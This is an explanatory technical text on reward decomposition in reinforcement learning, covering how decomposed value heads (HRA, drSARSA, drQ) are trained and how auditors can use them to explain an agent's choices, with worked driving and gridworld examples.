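# Using decomposed value estimates to audit why an agent chose an action

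## What a decomposed value estimate is and what an audit asks of it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by giving it a numerical reward after each action. Over many trials, the agent shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Often the reward is the sum of several parts chosen by engineers, such as progress towards a destination, safety and fuel cost, and the agent receives only the sum. A decomposed value estimate keeps the parts separate. For each part, the agent learns to forecast how much it will receive in the future if it takes a given action. An auditor who wants to know why the agent chose an action can then compare the forecasts for that action with those for the alternatives.

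### Rewards, policies and action values

In the standard example, a car in a racing game swerves. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) points out that an observer may be unable to tell whether the car swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid the penalty for a crash. An ordinary car on an ordinary road works just as well as an example, and it is the easiest way to introduce the basic terms.

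The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the car's position and speed, the lanes, and the objects ahead. An *action* is something the car can do next, here swerving into the next lane or staying in its own. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after an action, and the *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state. Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 three steps away counts as about 7.3. The *return* is the sum of the discounted rewards.

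The *action value* is the return to expect, on average, from taking action *a* in state *s* and following policy π from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big]$$

An action's value depends on the policy π that the agent follows from then on. For example, a swerve has a different value if a careful driver has the wheel afterwards than if a reckless one does.

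Suppose now that the reward has two parts, progress and a penalty for collisions, and that the car meets two situations. In one it comes up behind a slow lorry. In the other there is debris on the road. With made-up numbers, the values might look like this:

| | Lorry: swerve | Lorry: keep lane | Debris: swerve | Debris: keep lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Collisions | −3 | −2 | −1 | −4 |
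| Total | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The totals are identical in both situations, with swerving scoring 2 higher, so an auditor who has only the bottom row cannot tell them apart. But with the lorry, the car swerves to gain progress and accepts a little more risk, while with the debris it gives up some progress to avoid a crash.

### Why the parts add up

The table takes for granted that the parts sum to the total. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove that they do, under a stated condition. Let the reward be a weighted sum of *m* reward components, $R=\sum_i w_iR_i$. Define the component value $Q_i^{\pi}$ exactly as above, with $R_i$ in place of $R$. Then, for a given starting state and action,

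$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{\pi}(s,a)&=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_iR_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\\
&=\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\,Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line substitutes the weighted sum for the reward. The second moves the weights and the sum over components outside the expectation. This is valid because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the components rise and fall together, as progress and crash risk do in a fast car. The total on the left is the composite value.

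Each component can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the state, but the components must combine as a sum. Many rewards meet that condition. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), Ma, Subramanian and colleagues told a language model to write reward functions for a simulated racing car as weighted sums of several simple components. But some current rewards are not sums of this kind. The driving reward in *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies progress by factors for lane alignment, speed, comfort and other qualities, then subtracts two penalties for coming close to a collision or to the edge of the drivable area. The average of a product is not in general the product of the averages, so no choice of weights would turn separate forecasts of progress and comfort into the composite value. An auditor could still treat the whole product as one component and the two penalties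 as two more, but this would not separate progress from comfort, and those are presumably the parts one would most like to separate.

Every component value must also refer to the same policy, the π in the superscript. Suppose that after swerving, the car can drive on fast, with a progress value of 10 and a collision value of −6, or slowly, with values of 4 and −1. The composite value is 4 for driving fast and 3 for driving slowly. If the progress estimate assumes fast driving and the collision estimate assumes slow driving, they add up to 9, which neither way of driving earns.

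This happens in real systems. van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, gave a network one output, or value head, per component and trained each head towards the best policy for its own component alone. They noted that the resulting sum differs from the true optimal value. With non-negative weights the error can only go one way:

$$\sum_i w_i\max_{\pi}Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi}\sum_i w_i\,Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)$$

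On the left every component gets its own ideal driver, and on the right they have to share one.

For an audit, the heads must share the policy the agent actually follows. van Seijen and colleagues also tried a version in which every head estimates what would follow if the agent picked all its later actions at random. The additivity is exact in this version, and it performed best on a small task, collecting five fruits on a ten-by-ten grid. But the agent itself takes the action with the highest total, so the heads' estimates may be a good guide for choosing a move and still a poor account of what the agent's own behaviour will bring.

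Because the weights are separate from the component values, anyone can change the weights and recompute the composite without retraining anything. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) uses this to see how different tactical preferences would reorder the actions open to a player at a given moment. This is quick and useful, but as MacGlashan and colleagues point out, the component values still belong to the one policy the agent learned. They do not show what values an agent trained under the new weights would estimate or which actions it would choose.

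### Three questions that sound alike

"Why did the car swerve?" can mean at least three things, and a decomposed value estimate is relevant to each in a different way. We can add a comfort component to the earlier debris example. The road is rough in both lanes, so comfort contributes −5 whatever the car does.

| Component | Swerve | Keep lane | Difference | Better action without this component |
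|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 6 | 7 | −1 | Swerve |
| Collisions | −1 | −4 | +3 | Keep lane |
| Comfort | −5 | −5 | 0 | Swerve |
| Composite | 0 | −2 | +2 | |

An auditor who wants to know what the agent expected from each objective can look at the "Swerve" column, where the largest penalty by far is for discomfort. In a trained agent these figures are a network's estimates and can be wrong, and MacGlashan and colleagues warn against treating them as ground truth. They are also totals over the whole future, so they don't show when things happen. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore split the action value by time as well as by component in *TalkToAgent*, a system that answers plain-language questions about control agents. They get the future consequences by running a simulator forward, and these need not match what the agent's own network had learned to predict. A total also may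 not show what happens. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) recorded the states that a simulated taxi expected to visit, and found a case in which its best and second-best actions led to different plans that could not have been told apart by value alone, because they were worth the same.

An auditor may instead want to know which objectives favoured this action over another. The "Difference" column shows this, and the literature calls it a reward difference explanation (RDX). Comfort, the largest negative term when the swerve was considered alone, contributes nothing to the difference, and the collision penalty decides the choice. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) argues that people naturally ask why one thing happened instead of another. The answer depends on the alternative. Compared with braking hard, which would also avoid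 the debris, the same swerve might be better because it makes more progress. A finding that "safety favoured the swerve" is therefore incomplete unless it names the alternative.

The remaining question, which the last column covers, is whether the agent would have acted differently without a given objective. In this example, only removing the collision penalty changes the action. But the objective that most favoured an action did not necessarily decide it. Suppose the agent also had a penalty for near misses, which only a few driving studies have tried according to *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), and that it favoured the swerve by 2. The swerve would then still win by 1 without the collision penalty and by 2 without the near-miss penalty, so removing either one alone would not change the action, even though both favoured it.

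MacGlashan and colleagues introduced a measure called influence, which is how far the preferred action moves when one component is removed from the composite value. In their example, one component has a high value nearly everywhere but almost no influence, because the agent receives most of that value whatever it does.

"Without an objective" can mean either deleting one term from the current sum, as the last column does, or training a new agent that never had the term. A car trained with no collision penalty would drive differently everywhere, and might have reached the debris at twice the speed or never reached it. The last column also assumes that the agent takes the action with the highest composite value. Many agents instead have two networks, an actor that picks the actions and a critic that estimates the values used to train it. Deleting a term from the critic's sum doesn't change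 the actor unless the actor is then trained further.

In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) say that an explanation should come with a clear statement of the question it can answer, so that users do not mistake correlations for causes. This risk is high with value estimates because all three answers come from the same small table, and a bar chart of any column looks like an explanation of why the agent chose the action.

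### Value functions and reward models

A similar confusion arises with language models. Developers commonly train a chatbot using a reward model, a second model whose scores for the chatbot's responses serve as the reward. A value function, the general name for any estimate of future return, can look similar because both take in text and output a number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the reward model's task as "How good is this whole answer?" and the value function's as "How much reward remains from here?"

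A standard reward model learns from comparisons between finished answers to the same prompt, while a value function learns from what the current policy goes on to do, so its targets shift whenever the policy changes. Halfway through an answer, the value function predicts how the rest will turn out if the current policy keeps writing.

*Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes that the literature often blurs the distinction between reward models and value models, and sometimes uses the two terms interchangeably. It uses "reward model" for a model that scores a single step of reasoning, and points out that such a score leaves out how the step contributes to eventual success, which a value model estimates. The two quantities can coincide when an entire response is treated as one action, as it is in many implementations. Nothing follows that action, so its return is just its reward, and the value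 of a given response is the reward model's score (leaving aside the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point). In that setting, a value function still predicts the average score of the answers the chatbot would give to a prompt.

This difference matters in an audit. Some reward models have several attribute heads, each scoring a named quality such as correctness, and their scores can be plotted in the same kind of bar chart as the car's. But a low correctness score is a judgement of text that already exists, not a forecast, and it comes from the model that graded the response, not the one that wrote it. The score can help explain the grade, but an auditor needs separate evidence to tell whether it also explains why the chatbot wrote that response instead of another.

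### From faster learning to explanation

The researchers who first decomposed rewards were not trying to explain an agent's choices. In 2003, Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars divided a reward among several learning agents under one central policy. Van Seijen and colleagues wanted faster learning. A network can more easily approximate a value that depends on only a few features of the state, so they looked for components with that property and reached above-human scores on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. They noted that a reward can be decomposed in infinitely many ways. Their criterion for choosing a decomposition does not require the components to mean much to a human reader.

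In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018) put decomposed value estimates to a new use, explaining an agent's choices. Their agent again gathered fruit on a grid, this time with random lightning strikes that could kill it. They gave each fruit location its own reward type, and lightning another, and reused the learning method of Russell and Zimdars. They observed that without reward types, the explanation for preferring an action may be only the trivial one that the agent predicted more reward from it. Having a separate head for each type let a programmer see which fruits drew the agent to the right and how much lightning it expected on the way.

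Juozapaitis and colleagues then noticed that explaining an action requires more accurate component values than choosing one. An agent can play well even if its component values are individually wrong, provided that their sum still ranks the best action first. An explanation needs each value to be right, because the auditor reads them individually. The team found that earlier training methods could produce component values that did not describe the agent's actual policy, and they proved that a different rule converges to values that do, at least when the agent stores its values in a table. MacGlashan and colleagues later extended the approach to actor-critic agents and to continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. They used it mainly for debugging, to find out why an agent in training was failing to learn.

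## Splitting the reward into named parts

All of these methods start from a reward that somebody has already divided into parts. Dividing it sometimes takes very little work. In the standard Lunar Lander task, an agent sets a spacecraft down on a pad, and the program computes its reward by adding up nine terms. MacGlashan and colleagues only had to expose those terms to the learning algorithm. Two penalise engine use, one penalises a crash and one rewards a landing. The other five are shaping rewards, which speed up learning. They reward the agent for staying upright, keeping near the pad, moving slowly and touching down with each leg.

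An audit can use a split like this if the parts add up to the reward used in training and a reviewer can check what each part means.

### Finding everything that belongs in the sum

The agent maximises the sum of all its rewards, including shaping rewards, which are easy to leave off a chart because they aren't goals. MacGlashan and colleagues found that the shaping terms for angle, position and speed kept a large influence on the lander's choices throughout training, so a chart of only landing, crashing and fuel would omit much of what influenced those choices.

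Other terms do not appear in the reward code. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common actor-critic algorithm, adds an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for acting randomly enough to keep exploring. MacGlashan and colleagues give this bonus its own value head. *SLAC* (2025), which presents a method for training real robots, also treats the bonus as one more term in the sum.

With language models, an auditor should look for a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually a copy saved before this stage of training. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that developers traditionally put this penalty in the reward, but some now put it in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Only a penalty in the reward can have a value head. A penalty in the loss acts directly on the policy, so an auditor could miss it even with perfect component values. Some recent large training runs have no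 such penalty, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The auditor therefore needs to read the training code as well as the reward function.

Rescaling can also change the sum. GRPO, a popular method, samples several answers to one prompt, adds up each answer's rewards, and measures how many standard deviations each total lies from the group's average. *GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each reward separately before adding. If the correctness scores in one group have a standard deviation of 2 and the brevity scores 0.1, this makes a one-point difference in brevity count twenty times as much as one in correctness. The two rewards may have equal nominal weights, but those weights no longer describe what the model learned from.

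In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) suggest reward parts that a person can verify by looking. A flying robot that is choosing a landing site might get 1 point if the ground is flat and 1 if the site is away from crowds. Many engineers' labels are less clear. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) studied a popular reward for simulated driving that includes a term for matching the desired speed. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns this term in full. Some agents learned to sit through green lights and wait for the next red. A chart might well have credited that behaviour to "speed", so a reviewer has to check what earns the points as well as reading the label.

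### One reward, two explanations

Even a complete, clearly labeled split is only one of infinitely many ways to divide a reward. Grimm and Singh (2019) point out in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* that one can, for example, divide any reward into *n* equal parts or assign all of it to the first part. Nobody would choose either for an audit, but sensible splits can also conflict with each other.

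Suppose a car earns 3 points for each clear stretch of road it covers and loses 1 point for each stretch with debris. If it keeps its lane, it has time to cover four stretches, two of them with debris. If it swerves, it slows down and covers only three stretches, all clear. Ignoring discounting, keeping the lane earns 4 points and swerving earns 9.

One engineer gives every stretch 3 for progress and subtracts 4 for damage on each stretch with debris. Another gives the 3 only to clear stretches and subtracts 1 for damage on each stretch with debris. Both splits reproduce the reward exactly, because a stretch with debris totals −1 either way (3 − 4 or 0 − 1).

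| | Swerve | Keep lane | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split: progress | 9 | 12 | −3 |
| First split: damage | 0 | −8 | +8 |
| Second split: progress | 9 | 6 | +3 |
| Second split: damage | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Total under either split | 9 | 4 | +5 |

The agent, its policy and its reward are the same under both splits, but the explanations differ. Under the first split, the car gave up progress to avoid damage. Under the second, swerving was better for both progress and damage, and its advantage in progress was larger. Without the damage term, keeping the lane becomes the better action under the first split, 12 to 9, but swerving remains better under the second, 9 to 6.

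In general, one can add any function *f* of the state and action to one component and subtract it from another. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference between two actions' values for component *i*, and $\Delta_f$ is the same difference for *f*, then

$$\Delta_1'=\Delta_1+\Delta_f,\qquad \Delta_2'=\Delta_2-\Delta_f,\qquad \Delta_1'+\Delta_2'=\Delta_1+\Delta_2$$

In the example, *f* is −3 on every stretch with debris, so $\Delta_f$ is 6. Training on the sum does not favour one split over another. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves this for GRPO, where two answers with the same total reward get the same training signal however that total is split.

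An auditor can ask the developer to commit to a split in writing before training, so that no one can wait until after an incident and pick the split that makes the decision look best. Milani and colleagues describe choosing the split before training as the usual order. The chosen split may still not be the right one, so the auditor should also report what happens under at least one reasonable alternative.

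This takes little work if the value heads forecast plain events. Here, one head could forecast the number of clear stretches and another the number with debris. The forecasts would be 3 and 0 for swerving, and 2 and 2 for keeping the lane. Both engineers' charts are weighted sums of these counts, so the auditor can compute either chart without retraining. Under both splits, the swerve gains one clear stretch and avoids two with debris, but whether the car sacrificed progress for safety depends on what counts as progress.

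### Coarse parts and fine parts

Giving each event its own head soon produces many heads. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a chart of differences may explain less as the number of parts grows, which is why Juozapaitis and colleagues also proposed a shortened form, the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX). Splitting an objective into smaller parts can also change which objective looks most important. Suppose progress favours an action by 3 and safety favours it by 5, so safety has the taller bar. If safety is split into collisions, following distance and lane edges, each favouring the action by less than 2, progress has the tallest bar.

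Broad parts are easier to read. For a strategy game, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) suggests parts as broad as damage to enemies and damage to allies. But broad parts can hide a conflict. Kim and colleagues tested TalkToAgent on a controller that pumps water through four connected tanks and must hold two of them at set levels. Because the tanks are connected, improving one level can worsen the other. If an action were better by 6 for one tank and worse by 5 for the other, a single "water levels" part would show only an advantage of 1.

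It seems best to train a separate value head for each narrow part of the reward and add the estimates into groups for display, because narrow estimates cannot be recovered from a broad one. This holds only as long as the extra heads do not harm learning. Such harm is possible, since the simplest version of MacGlashan and colleagues' method performed clearly worse than ordinary SAC.

### Products, minimums and thresholds

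Designers sometimes have good reasons to combine components by something other than addition, even though separate component values then no longer add up. In a sum, enough of one thing can pay for a lack of another. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on training caregiver agents, notes that when safety is just one of several summed rewards, a run that scores 8 on its goal and commits a safety violation could beat a safe run that scores 5. A rule that multiplies the goal score by zero after a violation rules this out. Jaeger and colleagues also found that a product could train better. With small training batches, the summed driving reward gave the better driver. With batches four times as large, its driving score fell from 34 to 2, while the score under their own reward rose from 21 to 38. Their reward at each step is

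$$r_t=RC_t\prod_j p_{j,t}-T$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in that step, each $p_{j,t}$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that drops when the car breaks a rule such as the speed limit, and $T$ is a penalty at the end of the episode.

Suppose the car would earn a reward of 10, but it speeds and strays from its lane, and each fault halves the reward, leaving 2.5. Applying the speeding factor first attributes 5 of the missing 7.5 to speeding and 2.5 to the lane fault, while applying it second swaps these figures. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result, averages over the two orders and attributes 3.75 to each fault. All three splits add up to 7.5, so an auditor who uses one has to state the rule behind it. Taking logarithms would turn the product into a sum within one step, but the return adds rewards across many steps, and the logarithm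 of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms.

In this reward, a crash ends the episode and subtracts only 1, while the whole route is worth 100. If a car swerves to avoid a crash with 60% of the route still to go, the chart could show an advantage of nearly 60 for progress and 1 for avoiding collisions. These numbers would be correct, but most readers would conclude that avoiding the crash hardly affected the car's choice. To show that the car would have lost the progress by crashing, an auditor could add a head that forecasts collisions and give it a weight of zero, which leaves the composite value unchanged.

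When a reward is the minimum of several scores, one might credit all of it to the lowest score. If a car scores 8 for progress and 3 for safety, the reward is 3 and safety gets the credit. If the safety score then rises to 9, the reward rises to 8 and progress gets the credit. Making the car safer has therefore reduced safety's credit from 3 to 0.

A reward that depends on a combination of conditions is also hard to split. If a delivery robot earns 10 only when the parcel arrives both on time and undamaged, failing either condition loses all 10, so the two effects seem to add up to 20. It is less misleading to keep "on time and undamaged" as one component and report the probability of each condition alongside it.

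### Learning the parts when none exist

Sometimes the agent receives its reward as a single number, without the formula that produced it. Grimm and Singh trained a network to divide such a reward into parts that an agent could collect separately, so that a policy pursuing one part gains little of the others. On a small grid with a reward in each corner, dividing the reward into two parts split the grid into halves, and dividing it into four gave one part per corner. Some runs failed, including one that put all four rewards into the same part. In their main experiments, they made four decompositions each time and kept the best-scoring one.

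Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, look for the features of the state behind each part. A network turns the state into features, a mask $m^i$ selects some of them for part *i*, and a second network predicts that part of the reward from the selection. Training pushes the selections to be sufficient, sparse and distinct. Sufficient means that the predicted parts add up to the observed reward *r*, which the method enforces by minimising

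$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_i R_\theta(\bar\alpha^i,a)-r\Big\|_2$$

where $\bar\alpha^i$ stands for the selected features. Sparse means that each selection keeps as little as possible, and distinct means that the selections share little information. A further step trains the features to ignore irrelevant details such as the score on the screen. One version, R-Mask, has to find the parts from the total alone. Another, Q-Mask, receives the true parts and learns only which features go with them.

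The team knew the right answer in one test, a four-by-four grid with a treasure worth 2 and a monster worth −2. The ideal mask for the monster part keeps the positions of the agent and the monster and drops the treasure's. On a measure of distance from the ideal masks, where the team counts anything below 1 as effective, Q-Mask averaged 0.5 and R-Mask 1.9. So the version that had to discover the split did not separate the features properly. Its reward predictions for one state, with the treasure to the agent's right and the monster to its left, are also revealing:

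| | Right | Left | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Treasure" part | 2.29 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| "Monster" part | −0.29 | −2.19 | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| Sum | 2.00 | −1.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The sums are close to the truth, but the treasure part is about 0.3 too high for every action, and the monster part is 0.2 to 0.3 too low. These errors are the function *f* again, and training cannot remove them by comparing the sum with the total. They do little harm here because they are nearly the same for every action and mostly cancel when an auditor compares two actions, but errors that varied between actions would not cancel.

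On two Atari games, Lu and colleagues measured how often the agent would pick the same action from the masked features as from the full state. With R-Mask, the actions matched 85% of the time in Gopher and 66% in Ms. Pac-Man. Without the pressure to make masks sparse and distinct, the match rate in Ms. Pac-Man was 88%, but the masks kept nearly everything and closely resembled one another, so a high score does not show that the parts are separate. Even with that pressure, the masks for ghosts and energy pills often looked alike, since Pac-Man can eat ghosts only after eating a pill. The points for ghosts, pills and dots still add up, so this overlap violates the requirement that the parts be distinct, although Lu and colleagues describe it as a violation of additivity.

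The team named the parts last, by looking at the masks and deciding which was which, and they acknowledge that some of their conclusions rest on subjective assessment. NeurIPS reviewers had raised related doubts about RD2, a predecessor from 2020. One asked what would happen if the method had more slots than sources of reward, and another found it unclear how much the results depended on initial conditions. If the parts change from one training run to the next, their names are unreliable too.

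The best way to catch a misnamed part is to change the thing it is named after. Moving the monster should change the monster part's prediction, but moving the treasure should not. Erasing the on-screen score should not change any part's prediction. A log of events also helps. If the "ghost" part rises whenever Pac-Man eats a pill, the name is wrong or the part is a mixture. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses interventions to check learned factors in reward models. Such checks matter because, even under favourable conditions, the paper's theory guarantees recovery of the reward-relevant factors only up to an invertible transformation. Two factors *a* and *b* might be recovered as *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, which keep all the information but match neither name.

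### Rewriting the reward code

The task is easier when the reward code exists but returns only a total. In TalkToAgent, a language model reads the code and a description of the system, rewrites the function to return several parts, and names them. If the new code crashes, another model suggests a fix. For the water tanks, the original reward is

$$r_t=-\big[100\,e_{1,t}^2+100\,e_{2,t}^2+\lVert u_t-u_{t-1}\rVert^2\big]$$

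where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors in the two water levels and *u* is the setting of the pumps. This is already a sum of three terms with obvious meanings, so it is not a hard test of splitting. Kim and colleagues measured how often the system matched a user's question to the right tool (97.5% of the time at best, on 90 questions) and how reliably it could write alternative controllers. They did not measure the accuracy of the reward splits, for which they give one worked example, and the instructions for the model that checks generated code mention only controllers.

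An auditor could run the old and new reward functions on the same recorded states and compare the totals. This would catch a missing term, but not a swap of the two tanks' names. To catch a swap, the auditor would have to change one water level and check which part of the reward changes. Even a perfect rewrite of the reward function would leave out the entropy bonus, which SAC, the algorithm Kim and colleagues used to train their controller, adds separately. Because a language model writes the split, a second run might group or name the parts differently, so the auditor should save one checked version and use it for every decision.

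## Training value heads that describe the agent's own policy

Once the reward has a checked split, each part needs a value head whose forecasts hold for the way the agent actually behaves. Whether they do depends on one detail of the learning rule. A head learns from single steps of experience, each consisting of a state, an action, the rewards that followed and the next state *s′*. One step shows only the first reward of a long future, so the rule fills in the rest with the head's current estimate for the next state. For component *c*, it moves the estimate a little way towards the target

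$$r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a')$$

where $r_c$ is the reward just received from that component and *a′* is an action in the next state. The designer has to choose which action *a′* should be, and the finished estimates will describe an agent that acts that way.

### Three choices for the next action

Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three rules that differ only in this choice:

| Rule | Next action used in the target | Whose behaviour the values describe |
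|---|---|---|
| HRA | The best one for this component, $\arg\max_a Q_c(s',a)$ | A different ideal agent for each component |
| drSARSA | The one the agent took while exploring | The agent as it behaved in training |
| drQ | The best one for the sum, $\arg\max_a\sum_c Q_c(s',a)$ | The agent that always takes the action with the highest composite value |

HRA is the hybrid reward architecture of van Seijen and colleagues. The other two are decomposed reward versions of SARSA and Q-learning, two standard algorithms.

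After a swerve, the car in the earlier example could drive on fast (10 for progress, −6 for collisions) or slowly (4 and −1). Under HRA, the progress head learns from the 10 and the collision head from the −1. Under drQ, both heads learn from fast driving because it has the higher total. Under drSARSA, both learn from whatever the car did. If it drove fast 95% of the time and slowly otherwise, the values for that state would average 9.7 for progress and −5.75 for collisions.

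The rule behind drSARSA comes from Russell and Zimdars (2003). *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* showed that the whole agent behaves optimally if every part learns by SARSA, but not if every part runs its own Q-learning, as in HRA. drSARSA can mislead an audit because its values reflect the agent's exploration in training, which usually stops afterwards. Suppose an agent walks ten steps along a cliff edge and, during training, picks one of its four moves at random 10% of the time. Each step then has a 2.5% chance of taking it over the edge, or about 22% for the whole walk. With a penalty of 10 for falling, the cliff head settles at about −2.2, even though the finished agent never falls. Exploring less doesn't solve this, as Juozapaitis and colleagues point out, because the agent has to try actions it would normally reject to learn their values.

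drQ avoids both problems. Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted it from a 2004 algorithm for teams of cooperating agents by Jelle Kok and Nikos Vlassis, treating each reward component as a member of the team. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, had studied nearly the same rule under the name "empathic" planning. They compare the heads to advisers. An egocentric adviser answers as if it were in charge of all later decisions, which is HRA's rule, and an empathic one takes into account what the person asking will actually do next.

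### What drQ's theorem guarantees

Laroche and colleagues proved that the sum of the heads reaches the optimal value under the empathic rule. Juozapaitis and colleagues' theorem for drQ covers each head separately. Every component value converges, with probability one, to its true value under the optimal policy:

$$Q_c^{t}(s,a)\;\to\;Q_c^{\pi^*}(s,a)\qquad\text{for every } c,\ s \text{ and } a$$

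The theorem has three conditions. The agent must keep a table with a separate entry for every component, state and action. It must update every state-action pair infinitely often. And the step sizes $\alpha_t$, which set how far each update moves an estimate, must satisfy

$$\sum_t\alpha_t=\infty,\qquad \sum_t\alpha_t^2<\infty$$

so that they stay large enough to correct any early mistake but shrink fast enough for random noise to average out. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both.

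The usual proof for Q-learning relies on every update shrinking the error in a predictable way. drQ's updates don't do this at first, because the action with the highest sum keeps changing early in training, and a component's target can jump each time it does. The proof for drQ shows that the error does start shrinking this way after a finite number of updates. Roughly, this happens once the sums are accurate enough for the best action in each state to stay the same, because each head then only has to evaluate a fixed policy.

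That reasoning gets harder when two actions tie. Suppose a road forks, and one branch is worth 5 for progress and −3 for collisions, while the other is worth 3 and −1. Both total 2, so an optimal agent could take either, but the correct progress value just before the fork depends on which one it takes. In a trained agent with a near-tie, a small error in the sums can similarly flip the choice and change both component values by 2 while the composite value barely changes. An auditor who sees component values change sharply between two saved copies of an agent should check for this before concluding that its priorities have changed.

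Each head also needs all the inputs that the policy responds to, including features that don't affect the head's own reward. A comfort head that receives only data about the road surface can't predict that the car is about to swerve around debris. Laroche and colleagues give no convergence guarantee for empathic heads that receive only part of the input, although theirs converged in every experiment they ran.

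Neural networks break the first condition, because changing one estimate also shifts others. For large problems, Juozapaitis and colleagues apply the drQ rule to DQN, a standard deep learning version of Q-learning, and call the result drDQN. It stores past steps in a memory, trains on random batches of them, and uses an older copy of the network to pick the best action for the sum, so that the targets do not change at every update. RD2, the 2020 method for learning a reward split, uses the same rule for the next action, according to *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021). The theorem covers neither method, so the accuracy of a deep agent's heads needs to be measured.

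### Why an HRA agent walks into a wall

Juozapaitis and colleagues measured it in Cliffworld, a grid small enough for them to calculate every component value exactly. The agent moves north, east, south or west. A gold bar gives 10 points, one treasure chest gives 1 and another gives 15. The penalty is 10 points for a cliff and 20 for a monster (a caption in the paper lists the monster's penalty as 2). Reaching a treasure, a cliff or the monster ends the episode. The best policy goes around the cliffs, avoids the monster and takes the larger treasure. Cliff, gold, monster and treasure each had their own value head, a linear network whose only input was the agent's position. Each head is effectively a lookup table, so the test stays close to the conditions of the theorem.

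At intervals during training, the team calculated the exact component values of the policy the agent would follow at that point and averaged their absolute differences from the learned values. drDQN's error fell nearly to zero, and the agent found the best policy. The deep version of HRA kept a large error and did not learn the task. The deep version of drSARSA did as well as drDQN in both error and task performance, so the case against drSARSA depends more on the theory than on this experiment.

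In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent should have moved up. It moved right instead, hit the wall, and stayed there until the episode ran out. A simplified version with made-up distances shows why. Suppose the gold is four moves away, at a dead end among the cliffs from which the agent cannot return, and the discount factor is 0.99. The heads would then learn these values:

| | Take the treasure | Hit the wall | Step towards the gold |
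|---|---|---|---|
| HRA, treasure | 15 | 14.85 | 14.70 |
| HRA, gold | 0 | 9.61 | 9.70 |
| HRA, sum | 15 | 24.46 | 24.40 |
| drQ, treasure | 15 | 14.85 | 14.70 |
| drQ, gold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| drQ, sum | 15 | 14.85 | 14.70 |

Taking the treasure ends the episode, so the gold head's estimate for that action is zero. If the agent wastes a step on the wall, HRA's treasure head estimates 15 × 0.99 = 14.85 for taking the treasure one step later, and its gold head estimates 10 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 9.61 for going to the gold instead. The sum includes both rewards, although no single policy can collect both. Stepping towards the gold scores slightly lower than hitting the wall because it delays the more valuable treasure. After hitting the wall, the agent is in the same cell with the same estimates, so it hits the wall again.

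drQ trains the gold head on the agent's own policy, which is to take the treasure at the next opportunity, so the head predicts no gold after any of the three actions.

HRA's estimates explain the choice in one sense, because the agent picks the action with the highest sum. An auditor could correctly report that the agent hit the wall because its estimates for gold and treasure were higher for that action. But the estimates are badly wrong as a forecast of what the agent will receive, since an agent that hits the wall forever receives nothing.

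Laroche and colleagues call a state like this an attractor. In their simplest example, an agent can collect one of two rewards, which ends the episode, or stay where it is. Staying appears to be worth γ times the sum of both rewards. With rewards of 15 and 10, staying looks better than taking the 15 whenever γ is above 0.6. Making the agent act a little randomly does not help, because it strictly prefers to wait.

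The same thing happened in Pac-Boy, a maze game where each fruit gives a reward of 1 and touching a ghost gives -10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the egocentric agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 fixed this and gave near-optimal play, but it also made the agent short-sighted. With random noise added to the rewards, the egocentric agent could no longer reliably detect distant fruit. The empathic agent, with a discount factor of 0.9, did better than the egocentric one even when the noise in its rewards had a hundred times the variance.

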